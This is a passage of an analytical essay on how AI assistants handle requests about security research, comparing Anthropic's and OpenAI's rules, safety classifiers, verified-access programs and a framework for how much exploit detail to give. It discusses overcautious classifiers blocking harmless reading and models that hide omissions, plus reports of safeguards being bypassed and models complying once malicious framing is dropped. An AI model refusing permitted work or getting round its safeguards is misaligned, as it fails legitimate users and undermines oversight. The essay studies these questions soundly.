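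Her request counts as benign under Anthropic's list, both as education and as a question about a historical vulnerability. This is true whether or not she pastes the writeup. The answer would change only if she asked for a working exploit, because that would be exploit development.

Now suppose it is October 23, 2026, the day after the planned release of the PHP fixes. An administrator pastes in a public proof of concept for PHP2Shell and asks the model to paraphrase it in plain words. The two companies' positions are roughly reversed. OpenAI's exception covers pasted text however new it is, so the model may paraphrase the code as long as it doesn't add to or repair it. A flaw that became public this week hardly counts as historical on Anthropic's list, and a part-by-part account of an exploit is more than a high-level description. The closest item on the list might be exploit development.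 Since Anthropic says a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid Fable 5's classifiers, a block seems quite likely.

Anthropic's answer is better for the student. Explaining Log4Shell today gives attackers essentially nothing, so it makes little sense to refuse her the steps until she pastes in a page that anyone can read. The administrator's case is less clear, but I think OpenAI's answer is better there, provided that the model sticks to the paraphrase. Anthropic's caution more closely matches the danger that week, but the administrator also needed help most then, and a paraphrase that doesn't repair the code would have given attackers fairly little.

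The products may not behave this way, because the comparison is between two different kinds of document. Anthropic's list describes what the classifiers for one model should do, and the model itself could decline a request that the classifiers let through. OpenAI may also run filters that are stricter than the Spec.

### What the rules leave open

The largest gap in the rules is whether an assistant may walk a user through published exploit code. No item on Anthropic's list covers this, and OpenAI's rules can be read as allowing or forbidding it. Such requests are very ordinary, since defenders can't safely use published code they don't understand.

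Anthropic also doesn't say when a vulnerability becomes historical. Log4Shell surely qualifies, and PHP2Shell didn't in October 2026. Age alone would be a poor test, because an old flaw in cheap routers can still be dangerous, while a flaw in a web service may be harmless within a day if the operator has fixed it everywhere. A better test would be whether the affected systems have been fixed, although the assistant would have to look that up.

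Anthropic counts fixing a known vulnerability as benign and developing an exploit as high-risk. Testing a patch falls between the two, because the most convincing way to check a fix is often to try the exploit. An administrator can therefore get help fixing a vulnerability but may be refused help testing the fix.

Both companies seem to expect their models to use judgement in such gaps. OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that its models need to understand human intentions and values to act sensibly when their instructions don't cover a situation. Anthropic has a separate document, a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes it as emphasizing character and virtue, and the Spec as a set of rules of action. Claude may therefore handle an unlisted request better than the list alone would suggest, if the classifiers don't block its answer.

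Good examples would help a model trained on either approach. Mowshowitz mainly criticizes the new Spec because many of its examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A useful example for this subject would start with a published exploit that doesn't quite work and a user who asks for an explanation without saying why. It would then show one acceptable answer and one that a single extra sentence makes unacceptable.

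## Why do assistants block security articles, and do identity checks help?

When an assistant refuses to summarize a security article, the block may come from a separate safety classifier rather than the model itself. Many products run such a classifier, and the company may have deliberately set it to block a lot of harmless requests. Verified access spares some professionals these blocks, but it does much less for people who just want to understand something they read.

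### A filter outside the model

Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems, and they can only block an answer or let it through. But the model itself can explain how a flaw works without giving the steps to exploit it, or summarize an article without including the code.

Companies accept such an imprecise tool because a user who persuades the model to comply still has to get past the classifier. They can also replace a classifier quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new one for Claude Fable 5 in about two weeks.

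A classifier normally scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold stops some attacks that would otherwise get through, but it also blocks harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold low, and the probably harmless requests blocked as a result make up the safety margin. The margin is also meant to limit what jailbreaks can unlock. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifier, so if the margin is wide, they unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than at any earlier launch.

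A classifier can block reading that the rules allow. Anthropic classes news and education as benign, and says any blocks there are probably false positives caused by the margin. But the classifier has only the text to go by, and a request to summarize an exploit writeup may differ from a request for an exploit only in its last sentence. When someone pastes in a long writeup and asks for the main points, the message contains several thousand words about breaking into a computer and only a few harmless ones.

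Anthropic's classifiers are AI models, so they probably don't work from a list of words, but one with a very wide margin would look much like a keyword filter to users. Many users think the filters do look for keywords. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, told Franceschi-Bicchierai that anything in the vocabulary of cybersecurity seemed to set off Fable 5's filters. Podcast notes from GRC mention a developer who suspected words such as "unsafe" and "hook", which are common in ordinary programming.

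When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, which should be good enough to summarize almost any article. Other users have received only an error message. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code in April about new configuration options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer does something like save a change. The error message said that his request appeared to violate the usage policy and suggested switching to an older model.

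### Why most blocks hit harmless requests

Most of the requests that a very accurate filter blocks can still be harmless, because attackers are rare. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that catches 99 percent of the malicious requests blocks 990 of them. If it also blocks 5 percent of the 999,000 harmless requests, that adds 49,950. Only about 2 percent of the 50,940 blocked requests are then malicious.

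These figures are invented, but they are useful for comparing what a company could do about the problem.

| Filter | Malicious requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Same filter with a higher threshold: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Better filter: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 990 | 4,995 | 16.5% |

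The stricter threshold in the first row blocks 40 more malicious requests than the one in the second, but also 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each extra malicious request. Blocking that many may be justified if the malicious request would have produced ransomware that shuts down a hospital, but it is far too many if the request would have produced a summary of a news article. A single threshold for every request that sounds like security will therefore be too strict for requests for summaries or too loose for requests for exploits.

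A low share of correct blocks doesn't prove that a filter is bad, since even the best filter in the table is wrong in five out of six of its blocks.

The real rates for Fable 5 are not public. CSO reported Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5 percent of sessions fall back to the older model, but that figure covers sessions on every subject. In the chatbot logs that Kim and colleagues searched, under 1 percent of prompts concerned security or privacy, so Fable 5 could have blocked every security question it received and still have stayed below 5 percent.

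Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, had an experience closer to that. He told CSO that in early, informal tests, Fable 5 passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8.

### Claude Fable 5, June to July 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners, while Fable 5 was for everyone and had the strictest safeguards Anthropic had ever used. The company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before. CyberScoop reported that testers inside and outside the company had spent 1,000 hours on the model without finding a jailbreak that removed its safeguards altogether. In its launch announcement, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would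 be ideal" and would sometimes block harmless requests.

Complaints came within a day. Valentina Palmiotti, a well-known researcher at IBM, said that Fable 5 rejected anything even remotely related to security, including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Others reported that it refused code reviews. Suiche said it treated a request for secure code as security work, but he defended the caution, saying it was better to catch too many people at first and relax the rules later.

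On Friday, June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that the Amazon researchers had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Within three days of Fable 5's release, security researchers were angry that it blocked too much, and the government was angry that its safeguards could be bypassed.

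That Sunday, June 14, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. More than 100 people signed it, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that any model meant to write secure code must be able to judge whether code is insecure. If the government did regulate models, they wanted scientific evaluations, a democratic rulemaking process, and time for companies to fix problems. They also said Fable 5's protections had been so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day.

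Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting advanced models may sometimes be justified but need clear rules and consistent standards. The order had left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar abilities.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier, which Anthropic said would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said it found both extraordinarily strong.

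Users noticed the difference. GRC quotes one who wrote that this was "not the model that got banned" and another who couldn't search for unused code without being passed to Opus 4.8.

### Anthropic's reasons and Moussouris's objections

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the wide margin. First, it says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so a single serious gap in Fable 5's safeguards could do a lot of damage. Second, the margin allowed the company to offer the same model to the public for everything else, instead of holding back the whole model or taking a larger risk.

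Anthropic made the same choice in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, within two months of the launch, the company cut those blocks by about 85 percent while still barring riskier subjects such as virology. In cybersecurity, however, the first change after the launch made the filter stricter.

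Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, objected to both the export controls and the response to them. After reading the Amazon paper, she wrote for the company in June that the researchers had got their results with requests for defensive work. In her view, removing that ability would make the model worse at fixing flaws and checking the fixes.

After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that its safeguards were still slowing down defenders. Anthropic had described the downside as more blocks in routine coding and debugging, but defenders do that work all day. Most organizations will never qualify for Mythos, so they are stuck with the weaker fallback. Attackers can use open or foreign models, which US export controls don't cover. Moussouris also expected other US companies to make their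 filters oversensitive so that the government wouldn't single them out next. She would keep some safeguards but remove those most likely to hinder defenders.

She compares all this to the 1990s, when US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and browsers and websites used encryption that attackers could easily break. The comparison fits the export controls better than the classifier. Most people with a weak browser probably didn't know it was weak, while a Fable 5 user gets a notice and can ask elsewhere.

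Moussouris's argument about attackers' alternatives is very strong for reading, which open models handle easily, but weaker for exploit development. The open letter puts Chinese open models "only months behind" the best American ones, and a delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems. Her company helps clients manage vulnerabilities and she advises the Commerce Department, so she has a commercial interest in the subject and unusual knowledge of it.

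Anthropic doesn't claim that blocking articles is useful in itself. On requests to read articles, the two sides disagree only about whether these mistakes are acceptable in order to stop more dangerous requests. Knowing how many articles Fable 5 blocks and how many attacks the extra margin stops would settle this, but Anthropic has published neither number.

### Newer models and the November pause

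Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on September 1. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again share one underlying model, and this time Anthropic published their results in the same table. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through typed commands. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. If the safeguards still interfere with tasks like these, they very likely block some articles that are actually about attacks.

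According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 happened on the fallback model. So handing a suspicious request to a weaker model isn't necessarily safer.

No public test seems to measure how often the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, block security articles. Complaints from June are poor evidence about the current products, because the companies have changed them several times since.

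Anthropic is not satisfied with its own filters. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson conflates this pause with the six-week delay of the next model, which is a separate decision.

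Amodei (2026) argues more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. A company whose classifier isn't good enough for a new model can accept more misuse, widen the safety margin or hold the model back. Anthropic widened the margin in June and is now holding models back, which is better than a wider margin for people who read about security. It still has to build a better classifier, and whether that classifier blocks fewer articles will depend on the threshold Anthropic sets.

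### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's version of verified access began in April 2026 with one level and has had three since October 6. The company's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the three levels in detail.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking and confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
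| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations only | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations only | None |

Individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work and, by default, accept that Anthropic stores their data to look for misuse. The higher tiers require much more. A company's own red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, must provide evidence of an established security program and of its members' skills. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

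Approved users get looser filters on Claude's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not on Fable, so they avoid Fable's filter by switching to Mythos. Every tier prohibits some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

In July, Anthropic listed incident response and malware analysis as benign for Fable 5, so the classifiers were never supposed to block them. But in October it presented much the same work as a reason to apply for Defense Access, the lowest tier. The two documents cover different models, but Defense Access seems mostly to give people a way around false refusals.

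### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's program, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products, and has two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams for work such as malware analysis, incident response and deciding which vulnerabilities matter. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorized security assessments and vulnerability research. What users get depends heavily on the model.

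| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
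| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher who passes the check gets no extra access on GPT-6.2 Astra and must use an older model to benefit. This matters little for reading, because the older models can explain an advisory well. Even after approval, users get the same refusals as before until an administrator enables the looser treatment and they turn it on for the request.

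OpenAI promises "reduced refusals" and Anthropic promises "fewer interruptions", but neither gives rates. OpenAI omits them even for the models it built specially for security work. A security team therefore can't tell whether approval would remove nearly all of its refusals or only a few. Both companies could easily publish how often their filters block approved and unapproved users on the same set of harmless requests.

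### What a check can establish

The best argument for verified access is that some requests look identical whether a professional or a criminal sends them, so an assistant can tell them apart only by context. A user's claim to be authorized is weak evidence, and defenders who made one were refused more often in the study by Campbell and colleagues. A check outside the conversation gives the company better evidence.

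In the earlier example, suppose verified professionals send 400,000 of the million requests, all of them harmless, and the company switches the filter off for them. Wrong blocks fall from 49,950 to 29,950, and the filter still stops 990 of the 1,000 malicious requests. Everyone else is as likely to be wrongly blocked as before.

The benefit of identity checks depends on keeping attackers out of the verified group. If ten of the malicious requests came from attackers who had passed the check, all ten would get through, and the number of missed malicious requests would roughly double. Real programs keep some filters on for verified users, partly for this reason.

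Helton, who does red team work, was approved for the original program within a few days and called the process "wasn't exactly robust". Although his approval excluded ransomware, he reports that Claude Code still wrote some for him. He tested an older model in April, before the three tiers and their current requirements were in place, so his experience may no longer be typical. Identity checks also can't show what someone will do. A criminal may have a clean record or take over the account of someone who has one. Anthropic's requirements for multi-factor authentication and short-lived access keys should help against stolen accounts.

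Helton compares the program to "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify their customers, learn what their normal activity looks like and watch the risky ones more closely. He suspects that Anthropic may partly want legal protection in case somebody uses Claude in a serious break-in. The comparison also suggests a benefit, since a person whose passport is on file has more to lose from misuse than an anonymous user does, even if the check can't reveal that person's intentions.

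Verifying users' nationalities might also have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for Americans in June. That would not have helped defenders elsewhere, and having that option might make a government more willing to impose such an order again.

### Who gets left out

Anthropic doesn't offer the program on its free plan, and OpenAI accepts only adults. A 16-year-old learning about security, or a volunteer who uses a free account to maintain a small charity's website, is still subject to the standard filters of at least one of the companies.

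Anthropic's list of who Defense Access is for doesn't include reporters, policymakers or most students. It does include individual researchers, and some of these people could perhaps apply in that category. A university or newspaper could also apply as an organization, but it would have to explain its security work. A journalist who has to explain the PHP flaws by evening can't wait two days for a decision. Some people also have good reasons, such as protecting a source, not to hand over identity documents or let a company store their conversations.

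Small security firms face a different problem because both programs mainly cover an organization's own security. Anthropic requires a second approval before a firm can use its access for clients, and OpenAI doesn't let firms use Daybreak for customers. A small business that pays an outside consultant to look after its systems may therefore benefit less than a bank with its own security team.

Anyone can run an open model without passing an identity check. This weakens the case for verification on tasks that open models do well enough, such as summarizing and explaining. The case holds up much better for finding flaws that only the best closed models can find, and verification programs probably do the most good there.

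### Should reading require verification?

Assistants should not require identity checks for ordinary reading. Verification makes sense when the right answer depends on who is asking. A working exploit for a company's firewall, for example, is useful to the company's own testers but dangerous in a stranger's hands, so the assistant needs to know who is asking. It should give both the same answer when they want a list of affected PHP versions, a summary of an article, or an explanation of how a flaw works in principle. A detection rule helps an attacker slightly more, but defenders need so many of these rules that it would be a mistake to require an identity check for each one.

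Both companies' descriptions are largely consistent with this. Anthropic says people don't need its program to fix known issues or sort through security alerts, and OpenAI lists general defensive work among the uses of its standard models. Assistants block reading mostly because their filters are wrong or deliberately too broad. Identity checks don't correct the filters, and they make the remaining mistakes easier to ignore because the people most able to complain have been let through.

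Classifiers would work better if they relied more on the model's answer when a user asks it to read something. An exploit writeup is full of attack content, but a good summary of it contains hardly any, and Anthropic's classifiers already check what the model produces. A company could let the model read the article and block the answer only if it contains usable steps. The classifier would have to keep checking later answers, since a user could have the model read an exploit first and ask for a working version several messages later.

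Identity checks might be justified for only one reading task, walking through published exploit code, and only in the first days after a flaw becomes public, when a walkthrough could help attackers repair broken code. A company could limit walkthroughs to verified defenders until most systems have the fix, and still explain the exploit to everyone else in general terms. But this would help only administrators who already had approval, since even a two-day wait for approval is too long in those first days.

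Completing or adapting an exploit is a different matter, and both companies reasonably reserve most of that work for people they have checked.

Anthropic has also tried a way to help defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is greatest when users can access and steer a model directly, and much lower when they can receive only certain results, such as a patch or a security alert. A company could build a reading tool on the same principle. Anyone could enter a CVE number and get back the affected versions, the fix and a paragraph on what went wrong, without an account check or a wide safety margin. Such a tool would have served most administrators well on the day of the PHP fixes. It would be less useful to students, who usually need to ask follow-up questions.

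## How much detail should an answer contain?

An assistant that agrees to explain an attack still has to decide how much detail to give. Linder and colleagues offer probably the most systematic public method for deciding this. They rate a request on five dimensions, one of which is how much of an attack the model would handle. The scale for that dimension resembles the order of the six requests. They use the five ratings together to weigh the danger of an answer against its value to defenders.

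### The five dimensions

| Dimension | What raters estimate | Categories, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | The share of an attack that the model would handle if it fully complied | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user meant to attack | Negligible; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
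| Technical complexity | The expertise that the model's answer would show | Non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (10 years or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much better protected the user or their organization would be | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this or something very similar | Extremely rare or no legitimate use; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

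Raters judge offensive risk by what kind of harm could follow, how far it could spread, whether anyone would notice in time and whether the victims could undo it. Low risk means limited losses for a small group that can mostly recover. At medium risk, recovery takes months. At high risk, the damage can spread through a whole industry, and the category above that includes loss of life.

An answer has a moderate defensive benefit if it protects against one narrow vulnerability, and a significant one if it helps against several kinds of attack or greatly improves detection.

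Technical complexity is a reason both to give detail and to withhold it, because an expert-level answer can help both inexperienced defenders and unskilled attackers do things they couldn't do before. How often a request is expected mainly indicates how many honest users a refusal would affect. Rarity is also weak evidence of bad intent, since plenty of legitimate maintenance happens once a year or less.

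Linder and colleagues judge the danger of each answer separately, because they think a small number of capable attackers cause most of the harm. They add up the benefit across everyone who asks.

### How experts built the framework

Cybersecurity experts wrote requests that they considered benign, malicious or somewhere in between, and rated them on a draft set of dimensions. Then they looked for pairs of requests with identical ratings that a reasonable company might still want to treat differently. Each such counterexample showed that a dimension was missing or badly defined, so the experts revised the set and tried again until they could find no more obvious ones.

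In a published comparison, Linder and colleagues consider two similar requests for how to make a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, puts both in the same category. Linder and colleagues rate the Cisco request higher for risk and complexity and lower for legitimate frequency, because fewer people have a good reason to do this on such a device and an attack there is harder to detect.

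This process makes the framework good at separating the cases its authors thought of. They describe it as a synthesis of expert judgement, not an objective measurement. They report no test of whether a company using it would block fewer defenders or stop more attackers.

### Why the framework ignores stated intent

The raters had to ignore whatever users said about their purpose. Linder and colleagues justify this with two requests for the same actions: search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, download them and delete the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request that opened with an explicitly malicious introduction and complied with the other.

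Refusing someone who announces a crime is sensible, but it is worrying that the models complied when the announcement was missing, even though defenders rarely need to collect passwords and then delete the logs. The paper gives only one pair of requests and doesn't name the models, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

OpenAI found something similar in its own model o3. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same information about fireworks. The model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

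*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on tasks based on 50 vulnerable programs, then repeated the tasks with a few sentences of background, such as coursework or a job on a security team. Three models' responses barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request either way, but the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 53.4 percent to between 37.0 and 50.7 percent, depending on the background, so an honest defender who explains the situation may get less help from it. The share of risky requests that GPT-5.6 Terra refused fell from 54.5 percent to between 20.8 and 50.6 percent, so an attacker who invents a story may get more help from that model.

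Some researchers think a model should consider the user's intent. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenSafeIntent* that a model should help fully with a benign version of a task, give limited help if the intent is unclear, and refuse or redirect a malicious version. Yuan and colleagues mostly judge the answer instead of the user, but they make an exception for people who openly say they want to do harm, as do OpenAI's written rules.

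These positions are easier to combine than they look, because a stated bad intention is more believable than a stated good one. Attackers have good reason to claim good intentions, while hardly anyone gains by falsely claiming bad ones. An assistant can therefore give little weight to "I am authorized" and still take "I want to break into this" seriously.

### From ratings to a decision

Linder and colleagues leave each company to decide where to draw the line. Their framework includes three example rules, but they recommend none of them. The strictest uses two of the framework's five dimensions and allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two use all five dimensions, and one is much more permissive than the other.

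The paper gives the decisions of all three rules for 11 combinations of ratings. The permissive rule allows all of them except the combination of a meaningful contribution, high risk and negligible benefit.

Frequency can change the decision under the middle rule. That rule allows a request with a meaningful contribution, medium risk, apprentice-level complexity and significant benefit if legitimate users ask such things quite often, and refuses it if they rarely do. Technical complexity seems to matter less. When a request of this kind is quite common, raising the complexity from apprentice to practitioner or expert level doesn't change the decision under any of the three rules.

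A simple permissive rule matches all 11 decisions. Under it, the assistant refuses a request only if the contribution is at least meaningful and either the risk is at least high or the benefit is negligible. The example below uses this rule and the strict one.

### A worked example

Suppose the maker of Pellworth Hub, a fictional server that offices use to control door locks, printers and heating, publishes an advisory about a flaw. The flaw lets an outsider who can reach the Hub over the internet take control of it without a password. Version 6.2, released two weeks ago, fixes the flaw, which is present in every earlier version. The researcher who found it has published a writeup with proof-of-concept code that shows the flaw is real but does not take control of the Hub.

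| Request | Contribution | Risk | Complexity | Benefit | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The gist | None | Negligible | Non-expert | Moderate | Quite common |
| 2. Who is affected and what to do | None | Negligible | Non-expert | Moderate | Extremely common |
| 3. How the flaw works in principle | Minimal | Low | Apprentice | Moderate | Quite common |
| 4. How to detect its use | Minimal | Low | Practitioner | Significant | Quite common |
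| 5. A walk through the published code | Minimal | Medium | Practitioner | Moderate | Occasional |
| 6. Completing, adapting or running the code | Meaningful | High | Expert | Moderate | Quite uncommon |

These ratings are illustrative, and experts could reasonably disagree about several of them. The fifth request gets a medium risk rating because explaining an incomplete exploit may show the reader what is missing. The sixth gets a high rating because a finished exploit would work against every Hub that still runs an old version.

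Both rules require the assistant to refuse the sixth request, but only the strict rule requires it to refuse the fifth, the walkthrough. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules are least clear about walkthroughs.

The strict rule may be stricter than its description. One of the 11 published decisions under it was to refuse a request with low risk and moderate benefit, so the rule may require a significant benefit. But an answer about a single advisory usually protects against only one flaw, which makes its benefit moderate by definition. A company that applied the rule this way could end up refusing to tell an administrator which version to install, while still helping to write a detection rule. Linder and colleagues admit that the strict rule would block many legitimate requests. A better measure of benefit would also include how many people need the answer.

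Current products seem to follow a cruder rule than either of these. Saebo and colleagues asked ten models to find and explain flaws in 430 vulnerable programs, to write a minimal demonstration of each flaw, and to write an exploit. Security experts had scored every demonstration by how much work an attacker would still need to do. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a demonstration or exploit, including requests for 157 demonstrations that the experts considered less risky. The three open models refused almost nothing. No model refused the riskier demonstrations much more often than the less risky ones, and the largest difference was 9 percentage points.

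Some models were more willing to give explanations. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of 430 requests to look for and explain a flaw, although these tasks are harder and arguably more sensitive than explaining an advisory. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

### Changing one fact at a time

The same six requests can deserve different answers if the circumstances change.

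| Change to the Hub example | Ratings that move | Strict rule refuses | Permissive rule refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 and 6 | 6 |
| No patch exists yet | Risk of 3 and 4 rises to medium, risk of 5 to high | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 6 |
| The flaw is ten years old and nearly everyone has updated | Risk of 5 falls to low, risk of 6 to medium | 6 | Nothing |
| The Hub runs a hospital | Risk of 3 and 4 rises to medium, risk of 5 to high, risk of 6 to critical | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 6 |
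| The source includes no code | Contribution of 5 rises to meaningful, risk of 5 to high | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |

Without a patch, every Hub on the internet is vulnerable, and even a general explanation becomes more useful to an attacker. The strict rule sets a fixed limit on risk, whatever the benefit, so in this case it forbids helping with detection, which may be the only protection administrators have left. An assistant that weighed risk against benefit could describe the traces of an attack in full and explain the cause in only a sentence or two. It could also pass on any temporary measures the maker recommends.

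A ten-year-old flaw has few targets left if nearly everyone has updated. The strict rule then allows a walkthrough, and the permissive rule even allows a finished exploit, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic would give an ordinary user. But legitimate requests about the flaw also become rarer over time. A rule that treats rare requests as suspicious could therefore be hardest on students, who often learn from old flaws.

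In a hospital, the Hub might control ventilation and the doors to operating rooms, so an attack could kill someone. That raises the risk ratings but not the benefit ratings, which count the kinds of attack an answer protects against, not how much harm it could prevent. Under the strict rule, an assistant would therefore refuse to give an explanation to the hospital's own security staff, who need it most. It makes more sense to be stricter about the exploit and just as open about the fix, the cause and the signs of an attack.

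If the source includes no code, the assistant has none to explain. If it wrote its own demonstration to explain, it would be answering the sixth request, so under both rules it would refuse.

The kind of code matters too. Saebo and colleagues asked two open models to write exploits with and without a working demonstration. When the demonstration achieved nearly everything an attacker would want, it raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. Demonstrations one level weaker also helped, though DeepSeek improved only from 14 to 17 of 24. For nine flaws where the demonstration only triggered the fault, neither model managed to write an exploit. A published proof of concept that only triggers the fault is therefore much safer to explain than one that is almost a finished attack.

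### Answers between full help and refusal

An assistant can leave out some detail without refusing altogether. Yuan and colleagues train OpenAI's models to answer directly, give a high-level "safe completion", or refuse and suggest an alternative. During training, each answer is scored for safety and helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, and a safe but unhelpful one gets little.

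OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with the older o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. When the intent of a request was unclear, GPT-5 gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often, and its safe answers were also more helpful. The models differ in other ways, but a controlled experiment that changed only the safety training gave broadly similar results. Both models are now old, and OpenAI was testing its own method.

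High-level answers can still be unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models on ambiguous requests from several fields, including cybersecurity, and had another model grade the answers. The grader judged 58 percent of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52 percent of the direct answers. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely, the grader judged only 19 percent of the answers unsafe. The comparison isn't quite fair, because models may give high-level answers mostly to the most dangerous requests. But it makes sense that a high-level answer can reveal a weak point and that a concrete answer about a fix usually doesn't.

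This is a good reason to lead with fixes and detection when explaining published attack research. If someone asks for a walkthrough of the Hub code, the assistant can start with the fix in version 6.2 and how to check whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. Many people who ask about an exploit mainly want this information. A student might not, so the assistant should still go on to explain the code.

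It can then **explain the mechanism without the parameters**. In the Hub example, it could say that the server accepts a certain kind of message without checking who sent it, that the code sends such a message, and that the server's reply shows whether the flaw is present. It would leave out the message's contents and any values needed to reproduce it. A developer could still learn which check to add to their software.

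The assistant should also link to the original writeup so that readers can check the explanation and find more detail, and so that the author gets credit.

Most importantly, the assistant should add nothing to the attack that the source doesn't contain. It may explain general ideas, such as what a server does with a message, and add or correct advice about defence. It should not supply a missing step, repair broken code or guess a value. This limit is close to the transformation exception in OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) and just as easy to check, but it also works for a linked article.

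An answer doesn't have to include as much detail as the limit allows. If a source contains a complete exploit for a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, the assistant has good reason to include much less than the source does. If the assistant is working from memory, it should give only the general explanation, because it can't tell which details the researchers chose to publish.

Finally, the assistant should **tell the reader what it left out**. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic (2026) describes how it wants its model to behave, asks Claude to be open about any part of a task it isn't helping with, though Claude need not give its reasons. One sentence is enough, such as "I've left out the exact message the code sends." Without it, an administrator might assume the explanation is complete and build a detection rule on it.

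*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines "partial compliance" as giving general information that avoids specific guidance, without any sign of refusal, which creates an illusion of compliance. Users may well like such answers. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which reviews earlier research, people view a bare refusal more negatively than safe general information that leaves out harmful details. But user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an answer contains enough detail, because users can't object to an omission they don't know about.

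### Three objections

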